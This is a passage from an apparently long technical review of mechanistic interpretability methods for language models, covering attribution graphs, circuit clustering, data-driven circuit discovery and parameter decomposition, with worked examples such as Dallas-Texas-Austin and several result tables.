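| 2 | 102.6% |
| 3 | 314.2% |

The shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative, mainly those from a feature that responds to closing brackets. At the token "3", which follows two opening brackets and one closing bracket, the negative contributions cancel about two thirds of the positive one. On average, 83.8% of the opening-bracket contribution passed through a single attention head, which attends to brackets whatever the current token is. Its attention to a bracket decreases as more text follows, so the network appears to compute a weighted balance of recent brackets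 rather than an exact count.

This is a **local circuit**, one that explains an internal feature instead of the final answer. Finding it did not require knowing the correct nesting depth. However, the percentages show only where the activation came from, not whether any later component uses it.

A second example comes from the text "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM", which repeats "WebM". One feature is active on the second "Web" and raises the logit of "M". A feature for the token "M", active where the token first occurs, supplies 35.0% of that activation, and seven related features supply another 33.0%. Most of this contribution passes through one attention head in the sixth layer.

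Ge and colleagues also examined why that head attends to the first "M". An attention score is a product of information from the current token and information from the earlier one, so it can be split into contributions from pairs of features. The most important pairs combined a feature for "Web" at the current token with a feature at "M" indicating that the previous token was "Web". They traced the feature at "M" back to another head, which attends to the previous token. By following one internal target to the next, they found a sub-task of marking each token with the one before it.

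For the indirect-object task, they traced back from the final answer instead. They compared "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with a version that puts Mary first. The same attention heads were important in both, but the features were completely different. If Mary comes second, the model retrieves her as the name after "and". If she comes first, it uses a feature that seems to mark the main person or topic. This difference would not be visible in a circuit made of heads. The comparison covers only one pair of prompts.

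Tracing can also reveal what a feature means. Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and tried to interpret them without looking at the text that activated them. For one of these features, they traced a strong activation back to the following features:

| Token position | Contributing feature responds to |
|---|---|
| current token | semicolons |
| 1 before | years such as 1973 |
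| 2 before | surnames |
| 6 before | an opening parenthesis |

The researchers could identify these earlier features from the weights alone, by calculating which token embeddings activate them most. Before seeing the texts that activated the target feature, they guessed that it was active on semicolons in citations. Texts such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)" confirmed this, so the explanation wasn't just fitted to the texts afterwards. This feature is an easy case, though, because it detects a pattern of tokens that all appear in the prompt.

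### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended the method to all features active on a prompt at once. It studied two Anthropic models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, and a small 18-layer model. It used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the circuits, because one feature can replace a chain of similar features in successive layers.

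The local replacement model is built for a single prompt. It freezes the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer, and it adds an **error node** wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's. Its output on that prompt is therefore exactly the same as the original model's. The error nodes would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was, so this match is not evidence that the transcoder is good.

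An attribution graph has a node for each active feature, input token, error and likely output. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\; J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector. $J$ collects all the routes between their two tokens through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. It leaves out the MLPs, since the features have replaced them. Without attention, and with only one layer to write to, this reduces to the formula for two transcoder features.

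One backward pass from a feature's input gives all of the feature's incoming edges. With the largest transcoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku has on average 235 active features per token, so a 20-token prompt needs 4,700 passes. At 100 passes a second, that takes 47 seconds, compared with 6 hours and 40 minutes for the 2.4 million possible targets in the earlier example. Researchers therefore have time to use every active feature as a target, and the difficulty of choosing one lies largely in interpretation.

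### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It could do this by first working out that Dallas is in Texas, or it could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin.

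In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to raise the logit of "Austin". "Texas" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, so the state is an intermediate variable. The graph also contained a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by changing groups of features in the original model. They inhibited a group by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations.

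| Intervention | Effect |
|---|---|
| Inhibit "Dallas" | "Texas" weakens, "say a capital" hardly changes, and the model names other state capitals |
| Inhibit "capital" | "Say a capital" weakens and "Texas" hardly changes |
| Inhibit "say a capital" | The model's answer is no longer a capital |
| Inhibit "Texas" and activate "California" | The model answers "Sacramento" |

The California features came from a version of the prompt that mentions Oakland instead of Dallas. The swap is a much stronger test than inhibition because many kinds of damage could stop a model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, although they sometimes needed a stronger intervention when the new place was not a US state.

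Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, present an open-source library for building such graphs and use it to repeat the experiment in Gemma-2 2B. They multiplied the activations of the Texas features by −4 and those of the California features by 10. The probabilities of the next token changed as follows:

| Next token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
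| Sacramento | at most 3.6% | 30.3% |
| San | at most 3.6% | 11.2% |

Finding the same intermediate state in a different company's model is good evidence that the first result wasn't specific to one network or transcoder. It also fits Merin's finding that replacing the directions for a country at a city's token often changes which capital a model names.

But the interventions are much stronger than anything that happens in normal use. "San" also rises, and it begins many Californian place names. Some of the effect may therefore come from making Californian places more likely in general, rather than from looking up the state's capital. Asking the model for the largest city in the state containing Dallas would test this. If the later steps use the state as an input, the same swap should favour "Los Angeles" over "Sacramento".

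In the Dallas example, a person could easily have proposed the intermediate step beforehand. In a poem, tracing revealed a step that Lindsey and colleagues had not proposed. Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. But when they traced back from "rabbit", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were already active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the last word only if they did it at the line break. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some of them or because the model doesn't always plan.

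### What still depends on the output

Although every active feature has its own incoming edges, researchers normally start from the final answer to decide which features to look at. By default, circuit-tracer attributes from the fewest top next tokens that together cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten.

An unpruned graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

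$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the explained share of the behaviour by 20%. But it may also remove sub-tasks that serve some other purpose. For example, if researchers traced back from the first word of the poem's second line, they might lose the features for "rabbit", which matter mostly for a word several tokens later.

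A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes, so people label the features and group similar ones by hand. The "Texas" in the diagram is one such group. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this, but no method produced all the groupings they needed. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running the interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. Combining graphs from many prompts into one mechanism is also an open problem, which researchers have tried to address by clustering feature circuits.

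Researchers can also use the output to label internal activations by the words they tend to produce. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues, Anthropic, July 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens for this. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts, to identify concepts that the model is ready to output as words. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) places the representations of these concepts in a band of intermediate layers.

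A tool of this kind could work for an intermediate "Texas" that the model doesn't output, because the model often outputs "Texas" in other contexts. The tool doesn't need the correct intermediate value for the prompt being studied. It seems less suited to a variable such as bracket depth, which affects the model's output but is rarely stated in it.

### Errors, attention and missing features

On its own, without error nodes or frozen attention, the replacement model often gives a different answer from the original. Ameisen and colleagues found that the two models' most likely next tokens matched in 50% of cases when they used the largest transcoder (10 million features) for their 18-layer model. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so the rate could be higher on easy tokens. The 50% figure is for the 18-layer model, not Claude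 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had a larger average reconstruction error (21.7%, compared with about 11.5%).

The original model and the local replacement model may produce the same output through different mechanisms. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs' influence scores predicted fairly well which features depend on which, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between the scores and the effects of ablating one feature on another. The method therefore seems more reliable for a single step than for a long chain of steps.

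Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the search stops when it reaches one. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a scrambled-letter request for malware. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace the source of the refusal features. An intermediate step that the transcoder fails to learn could be missing from the graph in the same way.

Frozen attention can hide a step completely. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the predicted "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to option B but omits the key step of recognising 1945 as correct.

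Splitting attention scores into pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues did, would help, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. According to Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, later work has begun to include attention by adding sparse autoencoders to the graphs.

The graphs also normally leave out inactive features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name such as Michael Jordan. Because this sub-task switches these features off, its result doesn't appear in the graph. The researchers found the suppression by comparing prompts with known and unknown names, again using a counterfactual pair.

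The interventions also have a weakness, because each change applies across a range of layers and can have no indirect effects within that range. As Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge, its effects on features in those layers therefore match the graph by construction. They consider changes in the model's actual answer the best evidence, so the answer "Sacramento" counts for more than a weaker "Texas" feature. They also report that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

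### Starting from an attention head

*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces back from whole attention heads, so it doesn't need a transcoder to get an internal target. It treats attention heads and MLPs as the same kind of operation, a weighted sum of stored or computed vectors. If these weights are fixed at their values on the prompt, the model becomes a linear graph without any extra training. The paper's algorithm, UNPACK, works backwards through this graph and divides the credit for a result among the components that contributed to it.

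UNPACK also traces where a head's attention came from. A head compares a query, computed at the current token, with a key at each earlier token, and copies a value from the tokens that match. The algorithm traces the query, key and value separately, so it can find steps that a graph with unexplained attention patterns leaves out.

The walk can begin at any head instead of the final answer. The paper calls this *rerooting* and tests it on 100 indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, using connections that other researchers had established by patching. In the indirect-object circuit, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-Inhibition heads then steer the name movers away from "John", so that they copy "Mary".

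| Starting point | Expected source | Median rank | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query of a name mover | S-Inhibition heads | 1 | 100% |
| Value of an S-Inhibition head | Duplicate-token heads | 1 | 95% |
| Value of an S-Inhibition head | Induction heads | 2 | 96% |
| Key of an induction head | Previous-token heads | 3 | 98% |

The method recovered the kind of connection as well as its source. S-Inhibition heads had a median rank of only 10 for the name movers' keys. So tracing back from an internal head can recover known sub-tasks, such as detecting a repeated name, without a label for what the head computes.

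The researchers knew which heads to start from, however, because earlier work had found the circuit. The ranking also leaves out the first layer, whose components receive a lot of credit on almost any prompt. Chen and colleagues discovered this by comparing the prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. Without the repeated name, heads of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared 30 to 70 percentage points less often among the sources, while first-layer components appeared about as often. A component can therefore receive a lot of credit without belonging to the sub-task. Identifying the components that do belong again requires a suitable counterfactual, and the researchers had none for predicting a valid end year.

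### Does a feature mark the end of a sub-task?

A feature may represent the result of a sub-task, but it may also be only part of a result or an intermediate stage of a longer calculation. A transcoder's training objective doesn't require features to match steps that a person would recognise.

Some results support the objection. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", but no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders tended to have more specific features, so how finely a result is split into features depends partly on the transcoder's size. The transcoder's design can also affect the number of steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven features for Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer, and may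 have hidden a real process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other.

In the graph for Gemma-2 2B, the "Texas" group consists of six features that range from layer 4 to layer 20, so we can't tell from them at which layer the model finishes identifying the state.

Addition shows why a single feature may compute only part of a sub-task. Suppose we want a feature that is active exactly when two numbers add up to 5. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and possibly a constant. The inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active on the first two sums, it must also be active on at least one of the others, which add up to 4 and 6. The network therefore needs another layer of features between the two numbers and this feature.

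Ameisen and colleagues found such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model calculates 36 + 59 using one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. In the first path, features for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activate features for a sum ending in 5. The model combines the paths to get 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which has the right first digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91, not the 92 we would expect from 6 + 6.

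The researchers initially thought one of the "6 plus 9" features represented sums ending in 5. They found the mistake because they could test all 10,000 additions of numbers below 100. Nobody can test every possible input for a feature such as "Texas", so similar mistakes in language tasks would be much harder to notice.

The Dallas interventions do provide some evidence that the steps are separate. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but not "say a capital", while inhibiting "capital" did the reverse. If a single inseparable process produced the answer, we would expect each intervention to weaken both groups. The swap to California showed that later parts of the network respond to the state in roughly the right way. These results make it likely that working out the state is a separate step in the Dallas prompt, even though the researchers partly chose which features to group together as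 representing the state.

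## Grouping predictions that seem to use the same mechanism

An attribution graph covers one prompt, and researchers usually pick prompts that look as if they need several steps. They can instead collect thousands of predictions on ordinary text and group those that the network seems to make in the same way. This requires no labels, proposed variable or task definition. But a group doesn't necessarily correspond to a single sub-task, since the network may take several steps to make each prediction.

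### Clustering by gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a language model's abilities come in separate pieces, such as knowing a fact or continuing a numbered list. To look for these pieces, they compared which weights matter to different predictions.

For each prediction, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Attribution patching uses gradients with respect to activations instead. Suppose a layer computes $y = Wx$, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss at $y$. The gradient with respect to $W$ is then $g\,x^{\top}$, a table of products. For two predictions, the cosine between these tables at a single token position is

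$$\cos(g_1, g_2)\,\cos(x_1, x_2)$$

The two gradients are therefore similar mainly when the layer receives similar inputs and its output affects the loss in similar ways. If both cosines are 0.5, their product is only 0.25.

Michaud and colleagues computed the cosine $C$ between the full gradients for every pair of predictions and converted it to a similarity of $1 - \arccos(C)/\pi$. The similarity is 1 for gradients that point the same way, 0.5 for gradients at right angles and 0 for opposite ones. They then used spectral clustering to divide the predictions into a chosen number of groups so that similarity is high within groups and low between them.

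The method takes a lot of computation, so they applied it to the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million parameters outside its embeddings. They chose 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1, which means a probability above 90%, because a model may have no mechanism for tokens it predicts badly. They also excluded tokens that the model could have copied by completing a three-token sequence from earlier in the text, because such tokens are common and the method had grouped them poorly in early experiments.

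Most of the 400 clusters contained predictions of a single token, though usually for a shared reason. One cluster contained predictions of the next number in various sequences, so its answers differed. A second model, trained on simple stories, produced clusters for "time" after "Once upon a", for the comma after an opening phrase such as "A few moments later", and for nouns that had appeared earlier in the story. The researchers judged the clusters by reading them, and some did not make sense. Predictions in the single-token clusters also may not share a mechanism. The gradient in the last layers depends directly on which token is correct, so two predictions of the same token can look similar even if the model reached them differently.

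The method assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues say is probably unrealistic. When they compared Pythia models of different sizes, the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes instead of only once. According to their theory, this means several skills contribute to most predictions. They kept only low-loss tokens partly because they expected these to depend on a single skill. This filter is a drawback for finding intermediate steps, because it probably favours predictions that need none.

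They also tried the method on a small network that had learned 500 separate sub-tasks, with a switch in the input to select one. Gradients were more similar within a sub-task than between sub-tasks, but the cluster sizes did not match the known frequencies of the sub-tasks. Because each input used only one sub-task, the experiment tested whether the method could tell alternative sub-tasks apart, rather than whether it could split a computation into successive steps.

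### From clusters to circuits

A cluster shows which predictions belong together but not which components produce them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) added a second stage that automatically finds a circuit for each cluster. They used the same small model, but called it by its usual name, Pythia-70M, which includes the embeddings in the parameter count.

They tried clustering by activations, sparse autoencoder features, the estimated effects of those features, and weight gradients. For the gradients, they clustered up to 100,000 tokens. They compressed each gradient to 30,000 numbers with a random projection and used k-means, a faster algorithm that assigns each example to the nearest of *k* centres.

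The nodes of each circuit are sparse autoencoder features, plus error terms for what the autoencoders miss. Ordinary text comes without counterfactual pairs, so the researchers estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the negative log-probability of the token that actually came next. They added up each feature's effects over all token positions, averaged the totals over the cluster and kept the features above a threshold. The pipeline produced thousands of circuits without anyone naming a task.

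Marks and colleagues tested circuits of this kind on subject-verb agreement, a task they chose by hand. About 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia-70M's performance, while a circuit of single neurons needed around 1,500 to account for half. This comparison somewhat overstates the features' advantage, because an error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron. They describe evaluation as an open problem for the automatic clusters.

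They examined the circuits of two clusters that each seemed to represent one mechanism, and found that each contained more than one. Cluster 475 contains predictions of "to" before a verb. One group of features detects words that "to" can directly follow, as in "asked to". Another detects the object in phrases such as "direct the user to". These are different mechanisms for predicting the same word, and clustering did not separate them.

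Cluster 382 contains predictions of the next item in a sequence, as in "Step 1 … Step 2 … Step 3 … Step". Some features detect that the earlier "Step" was followed by 3 and copy information from the 3. Others turn a number or letter into its successor, and together they produce 4. This looks like two sub-tasks in sequence, copying and then incrementing. The researchers found them by interpreting the features in the circuit, and both kinds of sub-task were already known from earlier work on attention heads.

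### One circuit for several mechanisms

Most circuit studies still start from a human-defined task and average each edge's attribution score over the task's examples. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* argues that this assumes, without checking, that the model uses a single mechanism for all the examples.

To show what can go wrong, the researchers mixed two tasks on purpose. In one mixture, half the prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =". The other half were entity-binding prompts, which list the objects in several boxes and leave the model to name the contents of one box. They found circuits with EAP-IG in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept 5% of the edges. As before, a faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model:

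| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture of both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit doesn't work on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit doesn't work on addition, so the model probably uses largely different mechanisms for the two tasks. Yet a single circuit found on a mixture of the tasks does well on both. Of its edges, 28% are in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness therefore doesn't show that a circuit is a single mechanism, and a researcher who treated the mixture as one task couldn't have discovered the mistake from the faithfulness score.

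The same thing could happen within a single task. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with two or three people in an indirect-object sentence, or with letters instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. They counted a transfer as failed if the circuit fell short of the other variant's own circuit by more than the estimated noise. Over three models, this gave 136 pairs:

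| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that examples of one task can use different mechanisms. The 86 one-way cases are harder to interpret, because one variant might need everything the other needs plus something more. The totals depend heavily on entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the pairs. Many of these compare prompts that ask about entities at different positions in a list. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for the first entity scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

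### Grouping before averaging

The proposed remedy, data-driven circuit discovery (DCD), divides the examples into groups and then runs an ordinary circuit search on each group. The paper leaves the grouping method open and tests one version:

1. Compute an attribution score for every edge on each example.
2. For each example, mark the smallest set of edges that holds 99% of the total score, ignoring signs. Marked edges get a 1 and all others a 0.
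3. Compress each list of zeros and ones to 20 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the examples differ most.
4. Group the examples with k-means.
5. Find a circuit for each group.

In three mixtures of different tasks, every cluster contained examples of only one task, although the algorithm had no access to the task labels. It split the tasks more than necessary, dividing a mixture of indirect-object and sequence-completion prompts in GPT-2 small into seven clusters. Each task's circuits worked on that task but scored near zero on almost all prompts from the other. When the researchers divided the examples at random instead, every circuit worked on both tasks.

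Separating variants of one task was harder. For the seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred, the algorithm mostly put the two variants in different clusters. But cluster membership alone is weak evidence of different mechanisms, since prompts with letters and prompts with names could have different scores just because their inputs differ. A better test is whether each cluster's circuit works only on its own variant. The clusters clearly passed this test for four of the seven pairs and weakly for a fifth, while random groups passed it for two. For the remaining pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random groups.

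In the tests within a task, the researchers also set the algorithm's number of clusters to the number of variants, because the automatic choice produced too many clusters. Someone with an unfamiliar dataset would not know this number. The attribution scores still depend on counterfactual prompts that the researchers designed for each task. Marks and colleagues avoided this by setting features to zero, so their method works on ordinary text.

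### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Clustering predictions by attribution scores assumes that different scores reflect different computations. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a simple copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, some unrelated tokens and then A B C, and should continue with D. They drew the tokens from one of four frequency bands, from rare to very common words, or from a mixture of all four. They ran ACDC three times on each of these five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which produced 75 circuits.

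The circuits looked specialised, since in Pythia-1.4B an average of only 27% of a circuit's edges appeared in the circuits for all five conditions. But circuits from repeated searches on the same band differed almost as much (average overlap 0.39) as circuits from searches on different bands (0.37).

The circuits also worked across bands. In the four larger models, circuits from the two rarer bands had 92% to 97% accuracy on the two more common ones, and circuits from the common bands had 72% to 92% accuracy on the rarer ones. Edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. The researchers therefore concluded that the differences between the circuits come mostly from the search that found them.

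Two of their other tests are less convincing. In the first, they took the edges common to all conditions and added edges described as specific to one band. In Pythia-1.4B, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on that band and by 73.3 on the others. That 75.6-point gain is the entire gap between the common edges and the full circuit, yet in a separate analysis in the same paper, they found that edges unique to one band contribute almost nothing. The added edges therefore probably included many that several bands share, which we would expect to help on every band.

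The second test replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the answer changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. This would also happen if the inserted activations already contained the finished answer, however the model had computed it.

Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a control experiment to check whether their tests could miss real differences. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue: copy from the prompt or answer from memory. They first confirmed by ablation that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, the circuits differed in their edges and in what they could do.

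Different edges are weak evidence of different mechanisms, and failure to transfer is better evidence. The seven pairs in the DCD study provide this better evidence because neither circuit works on the other variant. The cases where transfer works in only one direction need more care, because transfer can be uneven even within a single task. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rare words scored 92% on common words, but circuits for common words scored only 72% on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. That explanation doesn't directly apply to the DCD study, which compared circuits with equal shares of the edges.

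Both studies leave open the possibility that DCD's clustering step separates examples that use the same mechanism, because it groups examples by their edges. In a large set of ordinary text, for example, it could separate rare words from common ones even if the model treats them alike. Testing each cluster's circuit on the other clusters should catch many such cases.

### Consistency and specificity

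Whether two predictions appear to use the same mechanism also depends on the type of component. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared heads and MLPs with single neurons in five language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks. For each prompt, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores. A task's circuit consists of the units selected for at least half of its prompts. With EAP-IG scores, they found:

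| | Heads and MLPs | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a prompt's units that belong to the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLPs are consistent across prompts but hardly specific to a task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components, 14 of them MLPs, were in the circuits for all six tasks. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but few neurons recur from one prompt to the next. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B behaved much like neurons, so they did not combine consistency with specificity.

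Coarse components can therefore make unrelated predictions look alike when clustering, while fine ones can make predictions of the same kind look unrelated. DCD's success in separating whole tasks suggests that connections between components carry more information than a list of the components. The low figure for neurons may be partly noise, but we'd also expect it if each task were a mixture of several mechanisms. Clustering could help distinguish these explanations. If the prompts use several mechanisms, the same neurons should recur much more often within a cluster than across the whole task, including on prompts that were not used to form the clusters.

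Clusters may also differ depending on the scoring method. Besides EAP-IG, Li and Subramani used relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with a different rule for passing credit backwards. For the same task, the circuits of heads and MLPs from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23. Circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56 when EAP-IG scored both.

### Steps that always occur together

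Even perfect scores would leave a basic limit. Suppose a network has one set of weights, A, for addition and another, B, for multiplication. To keep the example simple, let each prediction have a score of 1 for a set of weights that it uses and 0 for a set that it doesn't use:

| Prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| (2 + 3) × 4 = | 1 | 1 |
| (1 + 6) × 2 = | 1 | 1 |
| 2 + 3 = | 1 | 0 |
| 5 × 4 = | 0 | 1 |

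If the dataset contains only prompts like the first two, every pair has a cosine of 1. Clustering puts them all in one group, and the group's circuit contains both A and B. More prompts of this kind wouldn't separate A from B. If we asked for two clusters, the algorithm would have to divide the prompts by something else, such as the size of the numbers.

If we add prompts like "2 + 3 =", they can form a second cluster, because their cosine with the longer prompts is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71. The second cluster's circuit contains only A, so subtracting it from the first circuit leaves B. This requires examples in which one step occurs without the other. The addition prompts already meet that requirement, so prompts like "5 × 4 =" would be useful but not essential.

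In the DCD study, for example, the circuit from a cluster of three-number additions in Llama-3.1-8B also worked for two numbers, but the two-number circuit did not work for three. The edges found only in the three-number circuit are therefore candidates for the extra computation in the longer sum. They may not form a distinct second step, however. In GPT-2 small, for instance, it was unclear whether the model first adds two of the three numbers. Subtracting one circuit from the other also assumes that a network performs a step the same way alone and within a longer task, which it may not.

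Real scores vary in size, which might offer another way to separate A from B. If some of the longer prompts depended more on A and others more on B, a method could group weights whose scores rise and fall together across those prompts. Clustering the predictions instead would only sort the prompts by which step mattered more.

Ordinary text probably contains many examples in which one common step occurs without another. For example, a model may have to work out which state Dallas is in without having to name the capital. But if a step only ever prepares for one other step, the two would always appear together. Michaud and colleagues and Marks and colleagues also filtered out many predictions that a model can make by copying. Those predictions could help to separate copying from incrementing in cluster 382.

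These methods remove some or all of the human definition of a task, but they still group predictions by what affected the predicted token. Researchers could instead start from an internal feature, such as one for "Texas", by collecting the prompts on which it is active and grouping them by what activated it. This might separate prompts that simply mention Texas from those in which the model infers the state from a city, although someone would first have to choose the feature.

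## Splitting the weights into mechanisms

In the previous section's example, a network had one set of weights for addition and another for multiplication, but the weights of trained networks aren't already sorted this way. Researchers use parameter decomposition to try to sort them. They write the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few parts on any one input. They only require that the network's final output stays the same when they remove the parts that an input doesn't need, so they don't have to propose a variable, label an intermediate step or define a task.

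### One matrix, two ways to split it

In the two-neuron network from earlier, the neurons are u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c. We can write its first weight matrix as

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, which is a column multiplied by a row. The row determines what the term reads from the input, and the column determines where it writes the result. The first term reads a + b and adds it to both neurons. The second reads c, adds it to u and subtracts it from v. The first term therefore computes a + b, even though neither neuron holds that sum alone.

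We could also split the matrix by neuron, with u's weights as one part and v's as the other. To choose between the two splits, take a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0, which gives u = v = 3 and an output of 0, and remove some of the parts:

| Parts removed | Output, split into a + b and c | Output, split by neuron |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2.25 |
| Second | 0 | 2.25 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If we only removed both parts at once, neither part would seem necessary on this input in either split. Removing one part at a time shows that both are necessary in the split by neuron, while neither is necessary in the other split. In parameter decomposition, we prefer the second kind of split, in which we can remove the unneeded parts in any combination.

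In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) place three requirements on the parts. The parts must sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on each input, and each part should be simple, meaning it involves few layers and has a low rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of outer products of two vectors that add up to it. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as a single part.

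### The attribution-based method and its problems

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the predecessor of the current methods. In APD, each parameter component is as large as the network itself. For each input, APD scores every component with a gradient attribution, keeps the k components with the highest scores, and runs the network with only their sum as its weights. Training brings the output of this reduced network close to the original's and makes the full set of components add up to the original weights. It also penalises the total rank of the active components,

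$$\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_l \operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})$$

where $P_{c,l}$ is component c's share of weight matrix $l$, and $s_c(x)$ is 1 if the component is active on input $x$ and 0 otherwise. Because rank changes in jumps, the training used a smooth substitute.

Bushnaq and colleagues give three reasons for replacing APD. First, APD needs a lot of memory, since splitting a network with 28 million weights into 10,000 components would mean storing 280 billion numbers. Second, researchers have to choose k, the number of active components, in advance. Nobody knows this number for a realistic network, and even in toy models APD found the right components only for a narrow range of settings. Third, the gradient attributions APD uses to select components are often inaccurate. Errors do more damage here than in circuit discovery, because when APD selects the wrong component for an input, it also trains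 that component to handle that input.

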